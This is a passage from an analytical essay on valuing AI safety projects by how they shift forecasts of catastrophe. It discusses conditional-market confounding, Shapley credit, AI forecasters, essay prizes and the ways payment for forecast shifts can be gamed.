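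A hypothetical AI treaty shows how badly the gap can mislead. Suppose forecasters don't know whether they live in an alarming world or a calm one. In alarming worlds, which are 30% likely, the risk of catastrophe is 30% without a treaty, and governments sign one 60% of the time. In calm worlds, which are 70% likely, the risk is 5% without a treaty, and governments sign one 10% of the time. In both, the treaty cuts the risk by a third.

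| World | Treaty signed? | Chance | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarming | yes | 18% | 20% |
| Alarming | no | 12% | 30% |
| Calm | yes | 7% | 3.3% |
| Calm | no | 63% | 5% |

The forecast of catastrophe if governments sign is

(0.18 × 20% + 0.07 × 3.3%) / 0.25 = 15.3%,

and the forecast if they don't is

(0.12 × 30% + 0.63 × 5%) / 0.75 = 9%.

So the treaty seems to add 6.3 percentage points of risk, even though it reduces the risk in every world where governments sign it. The forecasters have made no mistake, because a signed treaty is evidence of danger. Of the worlds with a treaty, 72% are alarming, compared with 16% of those without one. Someone who had been out of contact and learned only that governments had signed should put the risk at 15.3%.

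A government deciding whether to sign needs a different number, the change in risk that signing would cause. If it signed in every world, the risk would be 0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 3.3% = 8.3%. If it never signed, the risk would be 12.5%, so signing lowers the risk by 4.2 percentage points. Statisticians write the probability of *X* after observing *T* as P(*X* | *T*), and the probability of *X* if someone brings *T* about as P(*X* | do(*T*)).

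The error can also make a project look better than it is. Suppose the treaty does nothing, but calm worlds sign it 60% of the time because their governments cooperate well, while alarming worlds sign it 10% of the time. The forecast is then 6.7% with the treaty and 17.3% without it, so the treaty appears to reduce the risk by more than ten percentage points. *Quick proposal* gives a similar example about a grant for Ajeya Cotra, who works on AI risk, to move into global health. The grant could look excellent because she would probably accept it only in a world where someone had already made AI safe.

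In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, Dynomight applies the same reasoning to a no-fly zone over Ukraine. Traders would bet on a higher risk of nuclear war if the American president declared one, partly because it could lead to fighting with Russia and partly because a president who declared it might be inclined to take other risks. In *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, the hidden cause is whether Kim Jong Un still leads North Korea, which affects both an American election and the chance of a nuclear attack.

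The bias disappears if forecasters know which world they are in. In an alarming world, they would say 30% without the treaty and 20% with it, which is correct. The bias arises when the decision reveals something forecasters didn't know, so it will be worst for projects whose backers have private information about the danger.

### Remedies and their costs

One remedy, proposed by Karger and colleagues, is to have forecasters imagine that the policy starts today. Forecasters should then answer 12.5% without the treaty and 8.3% with it. But governments couldn't really sign a treaty that appears overnight. Alarmed governments might enforce it, while calm ones might sign it and not enforce it. If the treaty did nothing in worlds with calm governments, it would lower the risk by three percentage points on average instead of 4.2, and forecasters would have to guess which sort of treaty the question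 meant.

Karger and colleagues would reduce this ambiguity by having teams estimate a policy's effect separately on each branch of a tree of possible events. In the example, the branches would be the alarming and calm worlds. This works only for hidden causes that someone has thought to put in the tree.

Another remedy is to make some decisions by lottery. A lottery is as likely to impose a treaty in an alarming world as in a calm one, so a treaty it imposed would not be evidence about the danger. If organisers let the bets count only when the lottery decides, the two prices should be 8.3% and 12.5%.

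No government will sign a treaty because of a lottery, but a funder with more good applications than money could use one to choose among the borderline applications without giving up much. If the lottery decides only one case in a hundred, though, traders get their stakes back in the other 99 and have little reason to do careful research. Organisers could address this by letting people bet the same money on many markets and then cancelling all but one at random. They would still need some way to settle the bets, and choosing between two small grants at random won't show which one made extinction less likely.

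*AI Safety Research Futarchy* describes a small trial of conditional markets by Geodesic, an AI safety startup. In 2025, Geodesic put nine research proposals on Manifold in three groups and promised to run the one with the best predicted results in each group. Traders predicted whether each project would lead to a post on the forum LessWrong with at least 50 upvotes, one with at least 150, a paper within nine months, its acceptance at a leading conference, and ten citations within a year. When a reader asked whether Geodesic would choose some projects at random, it declined, arguing that the proposals were similar in kind, that the market itself would make the decision, and that the projects' mentors were allowed to trade.

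Letting the market decide is not enough, as Dynomight shows with two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B is a trick coin that always lands the same way, and there is a 59% chance that it is heads. Traders bet on heads for each coin, and the organiser flips whichever has the higher price and refunds the bets on the other. A is the better choice, but traders may learn what B is before the market closes. If it is heads, its price will rise and they will win, and if it is tails, its price will fall and they will get their money back. So they pay more for B. When Bolton Bailey turned this into a real market, traders bid B far above A at first, although the prices were right by the time it closed. For the same reason, a market could overprice a speculative AI safety project that will either work brilliantly or achieve nothing.

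The economist Robin Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, accepts that prices in such cases are badly biased but thinks organisers can avoid the problem. The bias arises when new information appears after traders set prices but before someone makes the decision. Hanson would therefore let people with inside information trade, and have decision makers announce the timing of a decision just before making it. If the right moment is unclear, each market could include the option to wait.

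Geodesic met some of these conditions. Its mentors could trade, and the markets were due to close about two weeks after it announced them, so its refusal to randomise seems reasonable. An AI treaty would meet almost none of them. Negotiations would last for years while evidence about the danger kept arriving, and officials with secret assessments of AI systems are unlikely to place public bets. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* argues more broadly that the good record of prediction markets comes from markets that don't affect the outcome, so it may not carry over to markets that make decisions.

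The simplest remedy is to ask forecasters directly how much the treaty would change the risk. Someone who believed the figures in the table would say the treaty removes 4.2 points. Organisers could also ask for the separate figures and calculate the change themselves. If a forecaster's separate figures imply a reduction of 4.2 points but they answer directly that the treaty adds risk, they have probably mixed up the two questions.

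It is harder to design payments that reward honest answers. Dynomight proves that if a market cancels its bets whenever the final price is too low, no system of payouts can make traders always bid what they believe. Suppose two traders agree about what would happen if the final price were high enough, but disagree about what would happen otherwise. They expect the same winnings from any bet, because they get their money back in the cases they disagree about. They will therefore bid the same amount, and no one can learn their different beliefs from the price. A poll avoids this problem, but its organisers have to rely on forecasters' honesty or pay them to match one another. Dynomight still wants more conditional markets, provided that people treat the prices as they would any other correlation.

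### Two projects, one reduction

Even with a perfect causal forecast, a funder can give projects too much credit. Suppose one group develops a way to inspect data centres and another persuades governments to allow inspections. Together they cut the risk of catastrophe by two percentage points, but neither would reduce it alone. Removing either project would raise the risk by two points, so a funder who credits each project with that difference would assign four points of credit for a two-point reduction.

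Before-and-after comparisons have a different problem. If nobody expected either project, the forecast would stay the same when the first succeeded and fall two points when the second did, so the second would get all the credit.

The *Shapley value*, from the branch of game theory that deals with cooperation, divides the credit without double counting. Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, recommends it for charity. (This is the same person as NunoSempere.) The method imagines the participants joining one at a time, in every possible order, and averages what each adds on joining. If the inspectors join first they add nothing, and if they join second they add two points. Their value is

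½ × 0 + ½ × 2 = 1 point,

and the campaigners' is the same. If the inspectors could remove half a point alone, their value would be ½ × 0.5 + ½ × 2 = 1.25 points and the campaigners' would be 0.75. The values always add up to the total reduction.

Double counting can lead to bad decisions. Sempere imagines that Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. They can pool their money for a project that does 15 units of good, or each can fund a separate project that does 10. If each gets credit for all the good that would be lost without them, each gets 15 units for the joint project and only 10 for a separate one. Both then choose the joint project, and the world gets 15 units instead of 20. The Shapley value gives them 7.5 units each for the joint project, so they choose the separate projects.

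Removal can also give too little credit. Newton and Leibniz each invented calculus, so the world would have had it even if either one had not, and the removal test gives neither any credit. The Shapley value gives each of them half. Removal can also assign too little blame. If ten people each release a dangerous AI model that any of the others would have released anyway, removing one of them changes nothing. In Sempere's version of this example, each gets a tenth of the blame.

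But the Shapley value can mislead a donor who is choosing what to fund next. Suppose one project would lower the forecast risk of catastrophe by three basis points, and another donor is almost certain to pay for all of it. A second project would lower the risk by one basis point and has no other backers. A simple Shapley calculation would credit the new donor with half of the first project's effect, or 1.5 basis points, compared with one for the second. But the new donor's money would make almost no difference to the first project, so the second is the better choice, and the removal test favors it. It seems better to use the removal test to decide what to fund next and Shapley values to divide credit afterwards.

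Sempere acknowledges that a project's credit also depends on who counts as a participant. In one of his examples, an Indian state spends $60 million to vaccinate 30% of its ten million people, and a charity raises this to 35% by sending reminders that cost $100,000. If the state is one participant, the charity gets credit for 250,000 vaccinations, at 40 cents each. Counting the state as ten agencies that are all essential cuts the charity's credit by more than four-fifths, to about 45,000 vaccinations at $2.20 each, though the charity still costs less per vaccination than the state. A treaty would involve scientists, campaigners, diplomats and several ministries, with no obvious way to count them.

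The method also needs many forecasts. For two projects, forecasters have to estimate the risk with neither, with each one alone, and with both. Ten projects have 1,024 combinations, and 30 have more than a billion. A computer can estimate Shapley values from a sample of the combinations, but forecasters would still have to estimate the risk in hundreds of hypothetical worlds whose risks differ by a basis point or less.

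### Running the same AI forecaster twice

An AI forecaster could make these comparisons far more cheaply than people can. An evaluator would give a language model a record of events up to some date and ask for the probability of catastrophe, then remove one project from the record and ask again. The rest of the news would be the same in both runs, and the first answer would not affect the second. The evaluator could repeat each run thousands of times to average out random variation. If the difference between paired answers had a standard deviation of one percentage point, detecting a change of one basis point would take about 78,000 pairs. That would cost around $165,000 at FutureSearch's price of about a dollar a forecast.

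It is also unclear whether the model's answers are consistent enough to compare. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) tested AI forecasters against ten rules of probability. One rule was that the probabilities of an event and its opposite should add up to 100%, and another was that rewording a question shouldn't change the answer. A third was conservation of expected evidence. The models included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which much stronger systems have since replaced, so the results may understate what current models can do. FutureSearch's 2026 exercise is more recent, but its 17-point disagreement was between two different systems, so it doesn't show how consistent either system's own answers are.

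Paleka and colleagues scored each set of answers by the profit a trader could make by betting against the contradictions. The more consistent forecasters were generally more accurate, and for some consistency rules the correlation was above 0.9. This is useful for questions about 2100, because an evaluator can check consistency immediately. But their threshold for a failure was far too loose for valuing a project. A forecaster that gave a catastrophe a 10% chance and no catastrophe a 95% chance would pass their test. Those probabilities add up to 105%, and the extra five percentage points are 500 times the effect of a project that changes the forecast by one basis point.

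They also tried to make a forecaster more consistent by having it answer related questions and adjust its forecasts until they agreed. It became more consistent under the rules used for the adjustment but not under other rules, and its forecasts did not become more accurate. An evaluator who trained a model to give steady answers about projects would therefore have little reason to think the answers were right. For example, a model that ignored the project and always gave a forecast of 10% would be perfectly steady.

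Removing a project from the record is also hard. To remove the Active Site trial, an evaluator would have to delete the paper, the later reanalysis, the forecasters' second survey and every article about the results. Even then, the model's training data might include information about the trial. A model trained before the trial would avoid this problem, but its forecasts would probably be worse.

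If the project uncovered a danger, the paired runs could give its value the wrong sign. In the invented example of a test for dangerous AI systems, a model would forecast a 14.6% chance of catastrophe from the full record after an alarm and 10% from the record without the test, so a useful test would seem to have added risk. To get the right answer, the evaluator would have to leave the danger in both records and delete only the company's response. The comparison would then depend on a history the evaluator made up.

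Evaluators could at least test the method on randomised trials, by asking a model to forecast each group's success rate before the results are published and then checking whether it predicted the difference. This test is hard even for people, who badly misjudged the difference between the two groups in the Active Site trial.

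## Would it reward persuading forecasters or making news?

The difficulties so far would arise even if everyone wanted only the right answer. Paying for forecast shifts adds another, because it rewards any method that changes the forecast, including a persuasive essay or a well-timed announcement. Two funders have come close to this by offering prizes to people who could change the funders' own forecasts. Researchers have also watched forecasters spend months trying to change one another's minds.

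### The Future Fund's prize

The Future Fund, a philanthropic fund financed mainly by the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, announced its AI Worldview Prize in September 2022. It offered between $15,000 and $1.5 million for essays about the future of AI. Nick Beckstead, who wrote the announcement, said that the fund might be badly wrong about AI and that better answers could change how it spent hundreds of millions of dollars. He also wanted to find out whether large prizes are a good way to do philanthropy.

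The biggest prizes depended on Beckstead's own probabilities, which he described as betting odds he considered fair. An essay would win if it moved one of those probabilities past a threshold.

| Claim | Beckstead's probability | To win $500,000, move it to | To win $1.5 million, move it |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AGI arrives by 2070, humanity loses control of it and goes extinct or loses most of its potential | 15% | 7% or 35% | below 3% or above 75% |
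| AGI arrives by January 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% | below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI arrives by January 2100 | 60% | 30% | no prize |

For the first two claims the fund paid for movement in either direction, so a writer who thought the danger greater than 15% could win as much as one who thought it smaller. This is better than paying only for falls, but by Beckstead's own numbers a reassuring essay still had an easier path to the largest prize than an alarming one. To move from 15% to 75%, a coherent judge needs evidence 17 times likelier in a world heading for catastrophe than in a safe one. To move from 15% to 3%, the judge needs evidence only about six times likelier in the safe world. Conservation of expected evidence leads to a similar conclusion. The judge can allow at most a 20% chance of ever having good reason to say 75%, because 20% of 75% already accounts for the whole 15%. The chance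 of ending up at 3% could be as high as 88%.

Writers could also win without changing any forecast. The fund offered $200,000 for an essay that became the standard reference on one of the questions, and the same amount for the standard critique of the fund's position. It also promised $50,000 each for the three essays that most informed its thinking, and $15,000 each for several others.

The fund expected some people to doubt that a donor who had already spent tens of millions of dollars on AI would admit to a mistake, so the forecasting company Good Judgment would choose a panel of superforecasters to read some of the entries separately. If the panel thought the fund had wrongly denied an entry one of the big prizes, the fund would pay the entry's writer at least $200,000. Beckstead acknowledged that superforecasters had shown their skill only on shorter-term questions and compared the panel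 to a lay jury. The panel could add winners but couldn't remove any, so it offered no protection against a judge who was persuaded by a bad argument.

### Objections to the prize

Many readers objected to the design before anyone had won. In the comments on the Future Fund's announcement, Guy Raveh thought it strange to spend so much on changing one person's views when the fund could reward arguments that persuade many people. Oliver Habryka had started an essay arguing that the risk was high but felt stuck because he didn't know which of Beckstead's beliefs the disagreement depended on. Sempere wanted entrants to write about what drives their own probabilities rather than what they expect to convince someone else. David Thorstad asked for judges less worried about AI than the typical effective altruist.

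Sempere also objected to the thresholds. A writer who knows facts pointing in both directions will leave out those on one side, since a balanced essay is less likely to move the judge far enough. Two essays might together move the judge past a threshold that neither could reach alone, and then perhaps only the later one would win, though the rules allowed the fund to split the prize in such a case. Sempere proposed paying a fixed sum per "bit" instead. One bit, as usually defined, doubles or halves the odds of a claim. A move from 15% to 7% is about 1.2 bits and a move from 15% to 35% is about 1.6, so the upward move would earn about a third more.

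Owen Cotton-Barratt replied that small changes in belief are worth much less than their size suggests. Suppose a funder thinks AGI is equally likely to come soon or late, and splits its money evenly between projects for each case. If an argument raises its probability of "soon" to 51%, it shifts 1% of its money, and each shifted dollar does about 1% more good. If the argument raises the probability to 60%, the funder shifts 10% of its money, and each shifted dollar does about 10% more good. A change ten times as large is therefore worth about a hundred times as much. Sempere accepted that large changes might be far more valuable, but still thought that rewarding people for information is harder to exploit than rewarding them for changing minds.

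Cotton-Barratt's argument matters for any attempt to value projects by forecast shifts. A project that actually lowers the risk by two basis points is worth about twice as much as one that lowers it by one, but the value of correcting a funder's belief grows with the square of the correction. If an eight-point correction is worth $500,000, a one-basis-point correction is worth about 78 cents. One price per basis point can't be right for both kinds of change, so a funder has to know which kind it is buying, and it can't tell from the forecast alone.

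The prize also left out arguments that should have mattered to the fund. Michael Dickens pointed out that a tenfold increase in the expected cost of making AI safe would reduce the value of AI safety grants as much as cutting the risk from 15% to 1.5%, and would probably be easier to argue for. No threshold prize covered that cost. Beckstead replied that the fund had chosen to start with questions it could explain and judge fairly cleanly.

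Attention would partly decide which essays the fund considered seriously. The fund did not promise to read every entry. It expected to study a winning essay closely only after the essay had attracted a lot of praise or reached the fund through people it trusted. Geoffrey Miller defended upvotes as a sensible way to sort hundreds of essays. Raveh answered that the people voting on those forums mostly shared the fund's views already. Another commenter gave evidence that popularity is a poor filter. About half the winners of Open Philanthropy's recent prize for ideas about new causes to fund had received almost no votes or comments, and they won because the judges had committed to reading everything.

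Commenting on Daily Nous' *Change Their Minds, Win Money* (2022), the philosopher Daniel Weltman joked that he would promise to share the prize with the judges if they changed their probabilities. The problem is real, because judges can easily change the probabilities they state and no one can check whether they believe them. The Future Fund had some protection because it would use the judges' beliefs to decide how to spend its own money. Forecasters paid by someone else would have much less to lose by misstating their beliefs.

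No one found out whether the prize would have worked. FTX filed for bankruptcy in November 2022, before the deadline, and the Future Fund's staff resigned. Beckstead, writing in a personal capacity, said it was now very unlikely that anyone would pay the prizes.

### Open Philanthropy's contest

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, offered a replacement within weeks. *Pre-Announcing the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft, 2022) made essays eligible if they had been posted since 23 September, the date of the Future Fund's announcement. Open Philanthropy (2023) launched the contest in March and offered $225,000 in total for six essays, less than half the amount of a single Future Fund threshold prize. Writers could address either the probability of AGI by 2043 or the probability that AGI developed by 2070 would lead to an existential catastrophe.

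Open Philanthropy dropped the thresholds. Its judges gave 67% of the weight to how far an essay changed a judge's beliefs and 33% to how well it clarified the concepts involved. An essay could also do well without changing a judge's best guess, by changing how confident the judge was or by showing what research to do next. The first screening was blind, and every good-faith entry went on to a panel of judges, so writers did not need to become popular first.

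The judges remained anonymous so that nobody could write for one person's beliefs. Their probabilities of catastrophe ranged from about 5% to about 50%, so entrants had no single estimate to write for. But Open Philanthropy told entrants that its published work on AI broadly represented the panel's views, and named Ajeya Cotra, Holden Karnofsky, Joe Carlsmith and Tom Davidson as writers of some of it. A careful entrant could still work out which arguments the judges already accepted.

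Manifund's *AI Worldviews* (2023) let writers sell investors a share of any prize their essays won in the contest, so investors would profit if the judges liked an essay. This could give writers money early if they needed it, and the price would roughly predict the result. The arrangement would also give people who had written nothing a financial interest in what the judges came to believe.

Open Philanthropy received 135 essays and, according to Good Ventures' *AI Worldviews Contest Winners* (2023), awarded the money in August 2023. Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, lists two first prizes. One went to Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow, who argued that, judging by financial markets, investors don't expect transformative AI, whether safe or dangerous, in the next 30 years. The other went to Quintin Pope, who argued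 that evolution provides no evidence for a "sharp left turn", the idea that an AI system's abilities might suddenly outgrow its good behaviour. The other four winning essays included one that put the chance of AI systems deceiving their developers by default below 1% and one that estimated the chance of catastrophe from the record of comparable events.

The winners whose titles make their conclusions clear were all less worried about AI than many people who fund safety work. When a reader asked how much Open Philanthropy had changed its mind, Schukraft said the essays had not collectively moved the judges' views "a ton". He said it was unsurprising that the winners were more sceptical than the judges, because the contest had looked for the best challenges to the organisation's views. He gave no figure for how far any judge had moved.

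Without such figures, the results are hard to use. The judges sometimes rewarded an essay for arguing clearly for a conclusion they rejected, and Schukraft thought a different panel might reasonably have picked different winners. Zvi Mowshowitz, who had written a rebuttal to the essay on markets, complained that readers couldn't tell which of its points had persuaded the judges. Daniel Eth thought it obvious that markets weren't expecting AGI, while Matthew Barnett valued the attempt to test the idea but said that interest rates might fall if investors became excited about AI, which would undermine the essay's method. Readers can tell from the prize that the judges found the essay useful, but not whether anyone's forecast became more accurate.

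Another winner, Alex Bates's essay on "dissolving" AI risk, started an argument about averages. Bates combined survey answers by taking the geometric mean of the odds, which multiplies the odds together and takes a root. If one forecaster says 1% and another says 50%, their ordinary average is 25.5%, while the geometric method gives about 9%. Ted Sanders suspected at first that Bates had produced a lower number with no new information, though he softened this after rereading. Jaime Sevilla defended the method because it has a good record in combining forecasts, and thought Bates's real mistake was to treat the steps towards catastrophe as independent. If a funder paid for lower forecasts, a grantee could be paid for the roughly 16-point difference between the two averages by winning an argument about statistics, without changing either forecaster's mind.

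### How hard it is to change informed people's minds

Schukraft also announced a separate $75,000 award for the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which Open Philanthropy considered the best recent challenge to its views on AI. Open Philanthropy had not funded the tournament, though it recommended $6.3 million in grants for the Institute's later research.

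The tournament's 169 forecasters exchanged arguments from June to October 2022, but the specialists and superforecasters finished almost as far apart on AI as they began. If the two groups had learned the same things from each other, their estimates should have moved much closer together.

In the Institute's 2023 adversarial collaboration, the worried group's forecast fell from 25% to 20%, a change of 500 basis points, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, a change of two. A funder who paid by the basis point would therefore pay 250 times as much for persuading the worried group, although both groups changed their estimates by a fifth.

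Other attempts to persuade specialists also had little effect. Before the Future Fund's contest, Open Philanthropy had paid outside experts to review its reports on when advanced AI might arrive. The commenter nostalgebraist counted several strongly negative reviews and noted that Karnofsky, who had relied on the reports, said he had become more confident. Nostalgebraist asked why anyone would write for a prize when such criticism had failed. Davidson, who wrote two of the reports, replied that he had answered each review in writing and that the reviews were more positive than the quotations suggested. Forecasters who don't change their minds aren't necessarily stubborn, because the objections may be weak.

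The audience at Soares's Harvard talk was much easier to persuade, especially the people who had heard little about the arguments beforehand. If the same pattern holds elsewhere, a grantee paid by how much forecasts shift would do best to look for listeners who know little about the subject, and would waste money trying to persuade the best-informed people.

Such resistance would make a panel of experts hard to manipulate but also slow to notice good work. Four months of argument with well-prepared opponents hardly changed the tournament's forecasts, so a short report on a research grant would probably not change the panel's forecasts at all.

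### Paying only for arguments that improve accuracy

The persuasion score that Karger and colleagues proposed in 2022 rates an explanation by how much it reduces its readers' squared error. An explanation that moves a reader from 10% to 20% scores 0.17 if the event happens and −0.03 if it doesn't.

Whether the writer should expect to gain depends on the true chance of the event, *q*. For a reader who moves from *p* to *p* + *Δ*, the expected score is

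2*Δ* × (*q* − *p* − *Δ*/2).

For a move from 10% to 20%, this is positive when *q* is above 15%, the midpoint. A writer who believes the chance is 12% should not publish an explanation that will move readers to 20%, because on average it would leave them further from the truth. The writer does best by moving readers exactly to *q*, which earns (*q* − *p*)², so an honest essay earns more than an exaggerated one. Cotton-Barratt found the same square for the value of changing a funder's mind. Because of the square, small corrections earn very little, and a correction of one basis point earns a hundred-millionth.

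Karger and his co-authors would build tournaments around this score. Each team would choose explanations intended to move the other team's forecasts in the right direction. A team would score worse if it persuaded its opponents and made them less accurate, or if it ignored their good arguments and missed a chance to improve. They expect this to discourage political games, and give the example of a team that exaggerates how fast extreme weather is getting worse because its members want a carbon tax. If the exaggeration made other forecasters less accurate, others would find out and stop listening to the team. They would also run a version after events have resolved, in which teams explain their own mistakes and one another's.

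None of this works for extinction, which would leave nobody to pay or collect. The only score anyone could ever receive is therefore the one for a world where humanity survives,

*p*² − (*p* + *Δ*)²,

which is positive for every explanation that lowers the forecast and negative for every one that raises it. A writer who persuades readers to move from 10% to 1% would earn about 0.01 in every world where payment is possible. The loss of 0.17 falls only in the world where nobody can collect it. If 10% was right, the explanation made its readers less accurate on average, yet the writer would always profit from it. The writer would also have to wait until 2100.

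A funder might pay sooner by scoring readers against a later crowd forecast. But then an argument that persuaded both the readers and the crowd would earn full marks even if it were false. Scoring readers against a team that had never seen the argument would be better, but like any reciprocal scoring, it would not detect a mistake both teams shared.

### Announcements, timing and audiences

When no outcome can correct a forecast, a grantee has several easy ways to move it. Nobody has tested these with real payments, so any claim about how paid grantees would behave is inferred from cases where people moved forecasts for other reasons.

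A charity can be paid for announcing a plan that is never carried out. Suppose it persuades an AI company to promise outside safety tests, which would cut the risk of catastrophe from 10% to 9%. If forecasters think there is a 40% chance that the company will keep the promise, the forecast falls to 9.6% on the day of the announcement, and the funder pays for a drop of 0.4 percentage points. If the company abandons the tests a year later, the forecast should return to 10%, but the charity has already spent the money. A charity that knew the promise was empty would earn as much as one that expected the company to keep it. If forecasters learned that charities were being paid for announcements, they would start to discount them, and honest charities would earn less too.

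Forecasters sometimes respond to attention before anyone has acted. Three worried participants in the adversarial collaboration lowered their estimates because interest in AI risk had grown. They may have been right to expect action to follow, but a grantee who created interest that led to no action would have got the same response.

A grantee could also choose when to be measured. They could publish good news a week before an expert survey and save any awkward details for afterwards. When the Pentagon's declaration moved the market odds on Anthropic's valuation, someone paid at the low point would have earned twice as much as someone paid a little later. Where few people are forecasting, a single comment, which costs far less than a laboratory trial, might be enough to move the forecast, as Linch thought one had on Metaculus.

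A grantee could earn more by choosing its audience than by improving its argument. If an argument made every member of Open Philanthropy's panel cut their estimate by a fifth, the most worried judge would go from 50% to 40% and the least worried from 5% to 4%. The grantee would earn ten times as much by presenting it to the most worried judge. Open Philanthropy's panel was anonymous, which made it harder for grantees to choose their audience, and a funder could make it harder still by fixing the panel before any grantee applies. But the funder would still choose the panel, and a funder that wants to show its donors large results also has a reason to prefer worried forecasters.

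Replacing people with an AI forecaster would remove the social pressure but let grantees cheaply test many project descriptions and submit the one that scores best. Suppose a grantee runs 100 versions through a forecasting tool that costs a dollar a time. If the tool's answers vary at random with a standard deviation of one percentage point, the best version will look about 2.5 percentage points, or 250 basis points, better than the average. The grantee would have spent $100, and at Sempere's bargain price of about $5.4 million per basis point, the funder would owe more than $1.3 billion for random variation. A funder could write the descriptions itself and keep the tool's settings secret, but anyone with access to a similar tool could still practise on that.

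### Alarming results and advocates

Researchers would have a reason to withhold bad news, because a true warning would lower their score on a before-and-after measure. A team that ran the hypothetical test for dangerous AI systems could avoid every penalty by publishing the passes and hiding the alarms.

Forecasters could correct for this if they knew that the test was possible and could guess the team's habits. Suppose they think there is an 80% chance that the team has run the test, and they know the team would hide an alarm. When they hear nothing, they should reason that there was either no test or an alarm, and raise their forecast from 10% to about 19%. But many safety tests take place inside AI companies, where outsiders would not know which tests were possible or what the team tends to hide. Nobody outside would act on the hidden alarm, so whatever danger it had revealed would remain.

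Researchers sometimes have good reason to keep a result secret. The Future Fund refused to reward any essay it thought dangerous to publish, however much the essay changed its probabilities, and it gave writers a private way to submit such work. A team paid for changing forecasts could give the same reason for hiding a result that threatened its payment, and a funder who saw only the forecast couldn't tell caution from self-interest. None of the contests or studies described here includes an example of researchers hiding a result to protect a forecast. Active Site, which had no such payment at stake, published a result that many people had not expected.

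Advocates would face a different conflict, because raising concern is often their job. The campaign that improves a law's chances from 40% to 50%, and so lowers the risk by 20 basis points, might do so by convincing the public that AI is more dangerous than it had thought. If the public's median estimate of extinction risk rose from 2% to 4%, a funder who scored the campaign by that estimate would record a loss of 200 basis points, even though the campaign had made the world safer. The campaign could improve its score by telling people not to worry, but the law would then probably fail.

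Whether the campaign's score is positive or negative could depend on whom the funder asks. A successful campaign might raise the estimates of people who had never thought about the danger and lower those of experts who already feared it but were relieved that the government was taking an interest. The Harvard audience and the three worried participants in the adversarial collaboration suggest that both reactions are realistic. A funder who paid for rising estimates instead would reward alarm whether or not it was justified. AI companies would have the opposite incentive, since lower public estimates would help them sell products and avoid regulation even if no funder paid them for it.

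Paying for movement in both directions, as the Future Fund planned to, doesn't remove these problems. If one essay raised the forecast from 15% to 35% and another brought it back, a funder that didn't subtract one change from the other could pay both writers large sums even though the forecast ended where it began. The Future Fund would have avoided the worst of this by awarding only one prize in each of its largest categories.

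Even a contest that rewards both sides can influence which subjects people think about. Sam Duncan, commenting on the Daily Nous article, argued that essays dismissing the danger of AI still help make AI what everyone discusses, which draws attention away from problems such as climate change and American health care. He objected to a very rich person steering public debate this way. Whether this shift in attention is harmful depends on how serious the danger from AI is, which the contest was meant to find out. But a funder who counted only the change in its forecasts would ignore the shift either way.

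### When the forecast decides what happens

A forecast can also fail without any attempt to manipulate it, because a funder's response to the forecast changes the risk. Suppose a funder will pay for emergency safety measures only if the forecast of catastrophe is above 10%, and the measures would cut the risk from 20% to 5%. Forecasters who know this rule can't give a correct answer, because any forecast above 10% leads to a risk of 5% and any other forecast leads to a risk of 20%.

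Economists know this problem from central banking. In *Inflation Forecasts and Monetary Policy* (1997), Ben Bernanke and Michael Woodford examined the idea that a central bank should set policy to keep private inflation forecasts on target. If the bank always succeeded, forecasters would expect this and always forecast the target, so the bank could learn nothing from their forecasts about what it needed to do. Bernanke and Woodford showed that under a strict rule of this kind, usually no set of forecasts is consistent with the resulting policy. They concluded that a bank still needs its own model of the economy.

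Philip Bond, Itay Goldstein and Edward Prescott found a similar problem with share prices in *Market-Based Corrective Actions* (2010). A company's directors might take a falling price as a sign that they should replace the chief executive. But traders who expect the directors to do this will also expect the company to recover, so they will keep the price up. The same price could then mean that the company is healthy, or that it is troubled and traders expect the directors to rescue it. A forecast of AI catastrophe would be just as ambiguous if forecasters trusted governments to respond to danger. A forecast of 5% might mean that AI was safe, or that it was dangerous and someone was about to act. If everyone took the 5% as a reason to relax, no one would act. Bond and his colleagues found that prices help most when decision-makers have good information of their own, because they can then tell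 the two cases apart.

The funder could avoid the contradiction by responding gradually. Suppose it makes no effort at a forecast of 5%, full effort at 20%, and a proportionate effort in between. A forecast of 12.5% then leads to half effort, which lowers the risk from 20% to 12.5%. The forecast is correct, but full effort would have lowered the risk to 5%.

The gradual rule also makes misleading arguments dangerous. If someone wrongly persuades the forecasters to say 8%, the funder cuts its effort to a fifth, and the risk rises to 17%. A funder that pays for forecast shifts would reward the persuader for lowering the forecast by 4.5 percentage points, even though the persuader had raised the actual risk by the same amount.

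## Which uses of forecasts avoid these faults?

Most of the faults described so far come from treating a lower forecast as an achievement. A funder can use forecasts without doing this by valuing a study for how much people should learn from it, whatever it finds, or by forecasting outcomes that arrive within a few years and then checking the forecasts. People have tried both approaches, and each still has some of the same faults.

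### Valuing a study by how much people would learn

A question's *value of information* is the average amount its answer is expected to change a forecast. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) used this measure to rank questions by how much their answers would inform forecasts of human extinction caused by AI.

Their definition starts with the size of an update. If learning something moves a forecast from *b* to *a*, the size of the update is

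D(*a*, *b*) = *a* × log₂(*a*/*b*) + (1 − *a*) × log₂((1 − *a*)/(1 − *b*)).

Statisticians call this the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is zero if the forecast stays the same and positive if it moves in either direction. The units are bits, and one bit is the most anyone can learn from a yes-or-no question. Let *U* be the catastrophe and *c* an event that would change the forecast. The value of information is the average update, weighted by how likely each answer is:

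VOI = P(*c*) × D(P(*U* | *c*), P(*U*)) + P(not *c*) × D(P(*U* | not *c*), P(*U*)).

People who are already nearly certain can't learn much. Someone who puts the risk at one in a million can give at most a one-in-a-thousand chance to ever learning something that would raise it to 0.1%. McCaslin and colleagues therefore divide the value of information by the largest value it could have for that person, which is the value of finding out for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. For a forecast of *p*, that maximum is

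−*p* × log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) × log₂(1 − *p*).

The result is a *percentage of maximum*, the share of a person's uncertainty that the answer would remove on average.

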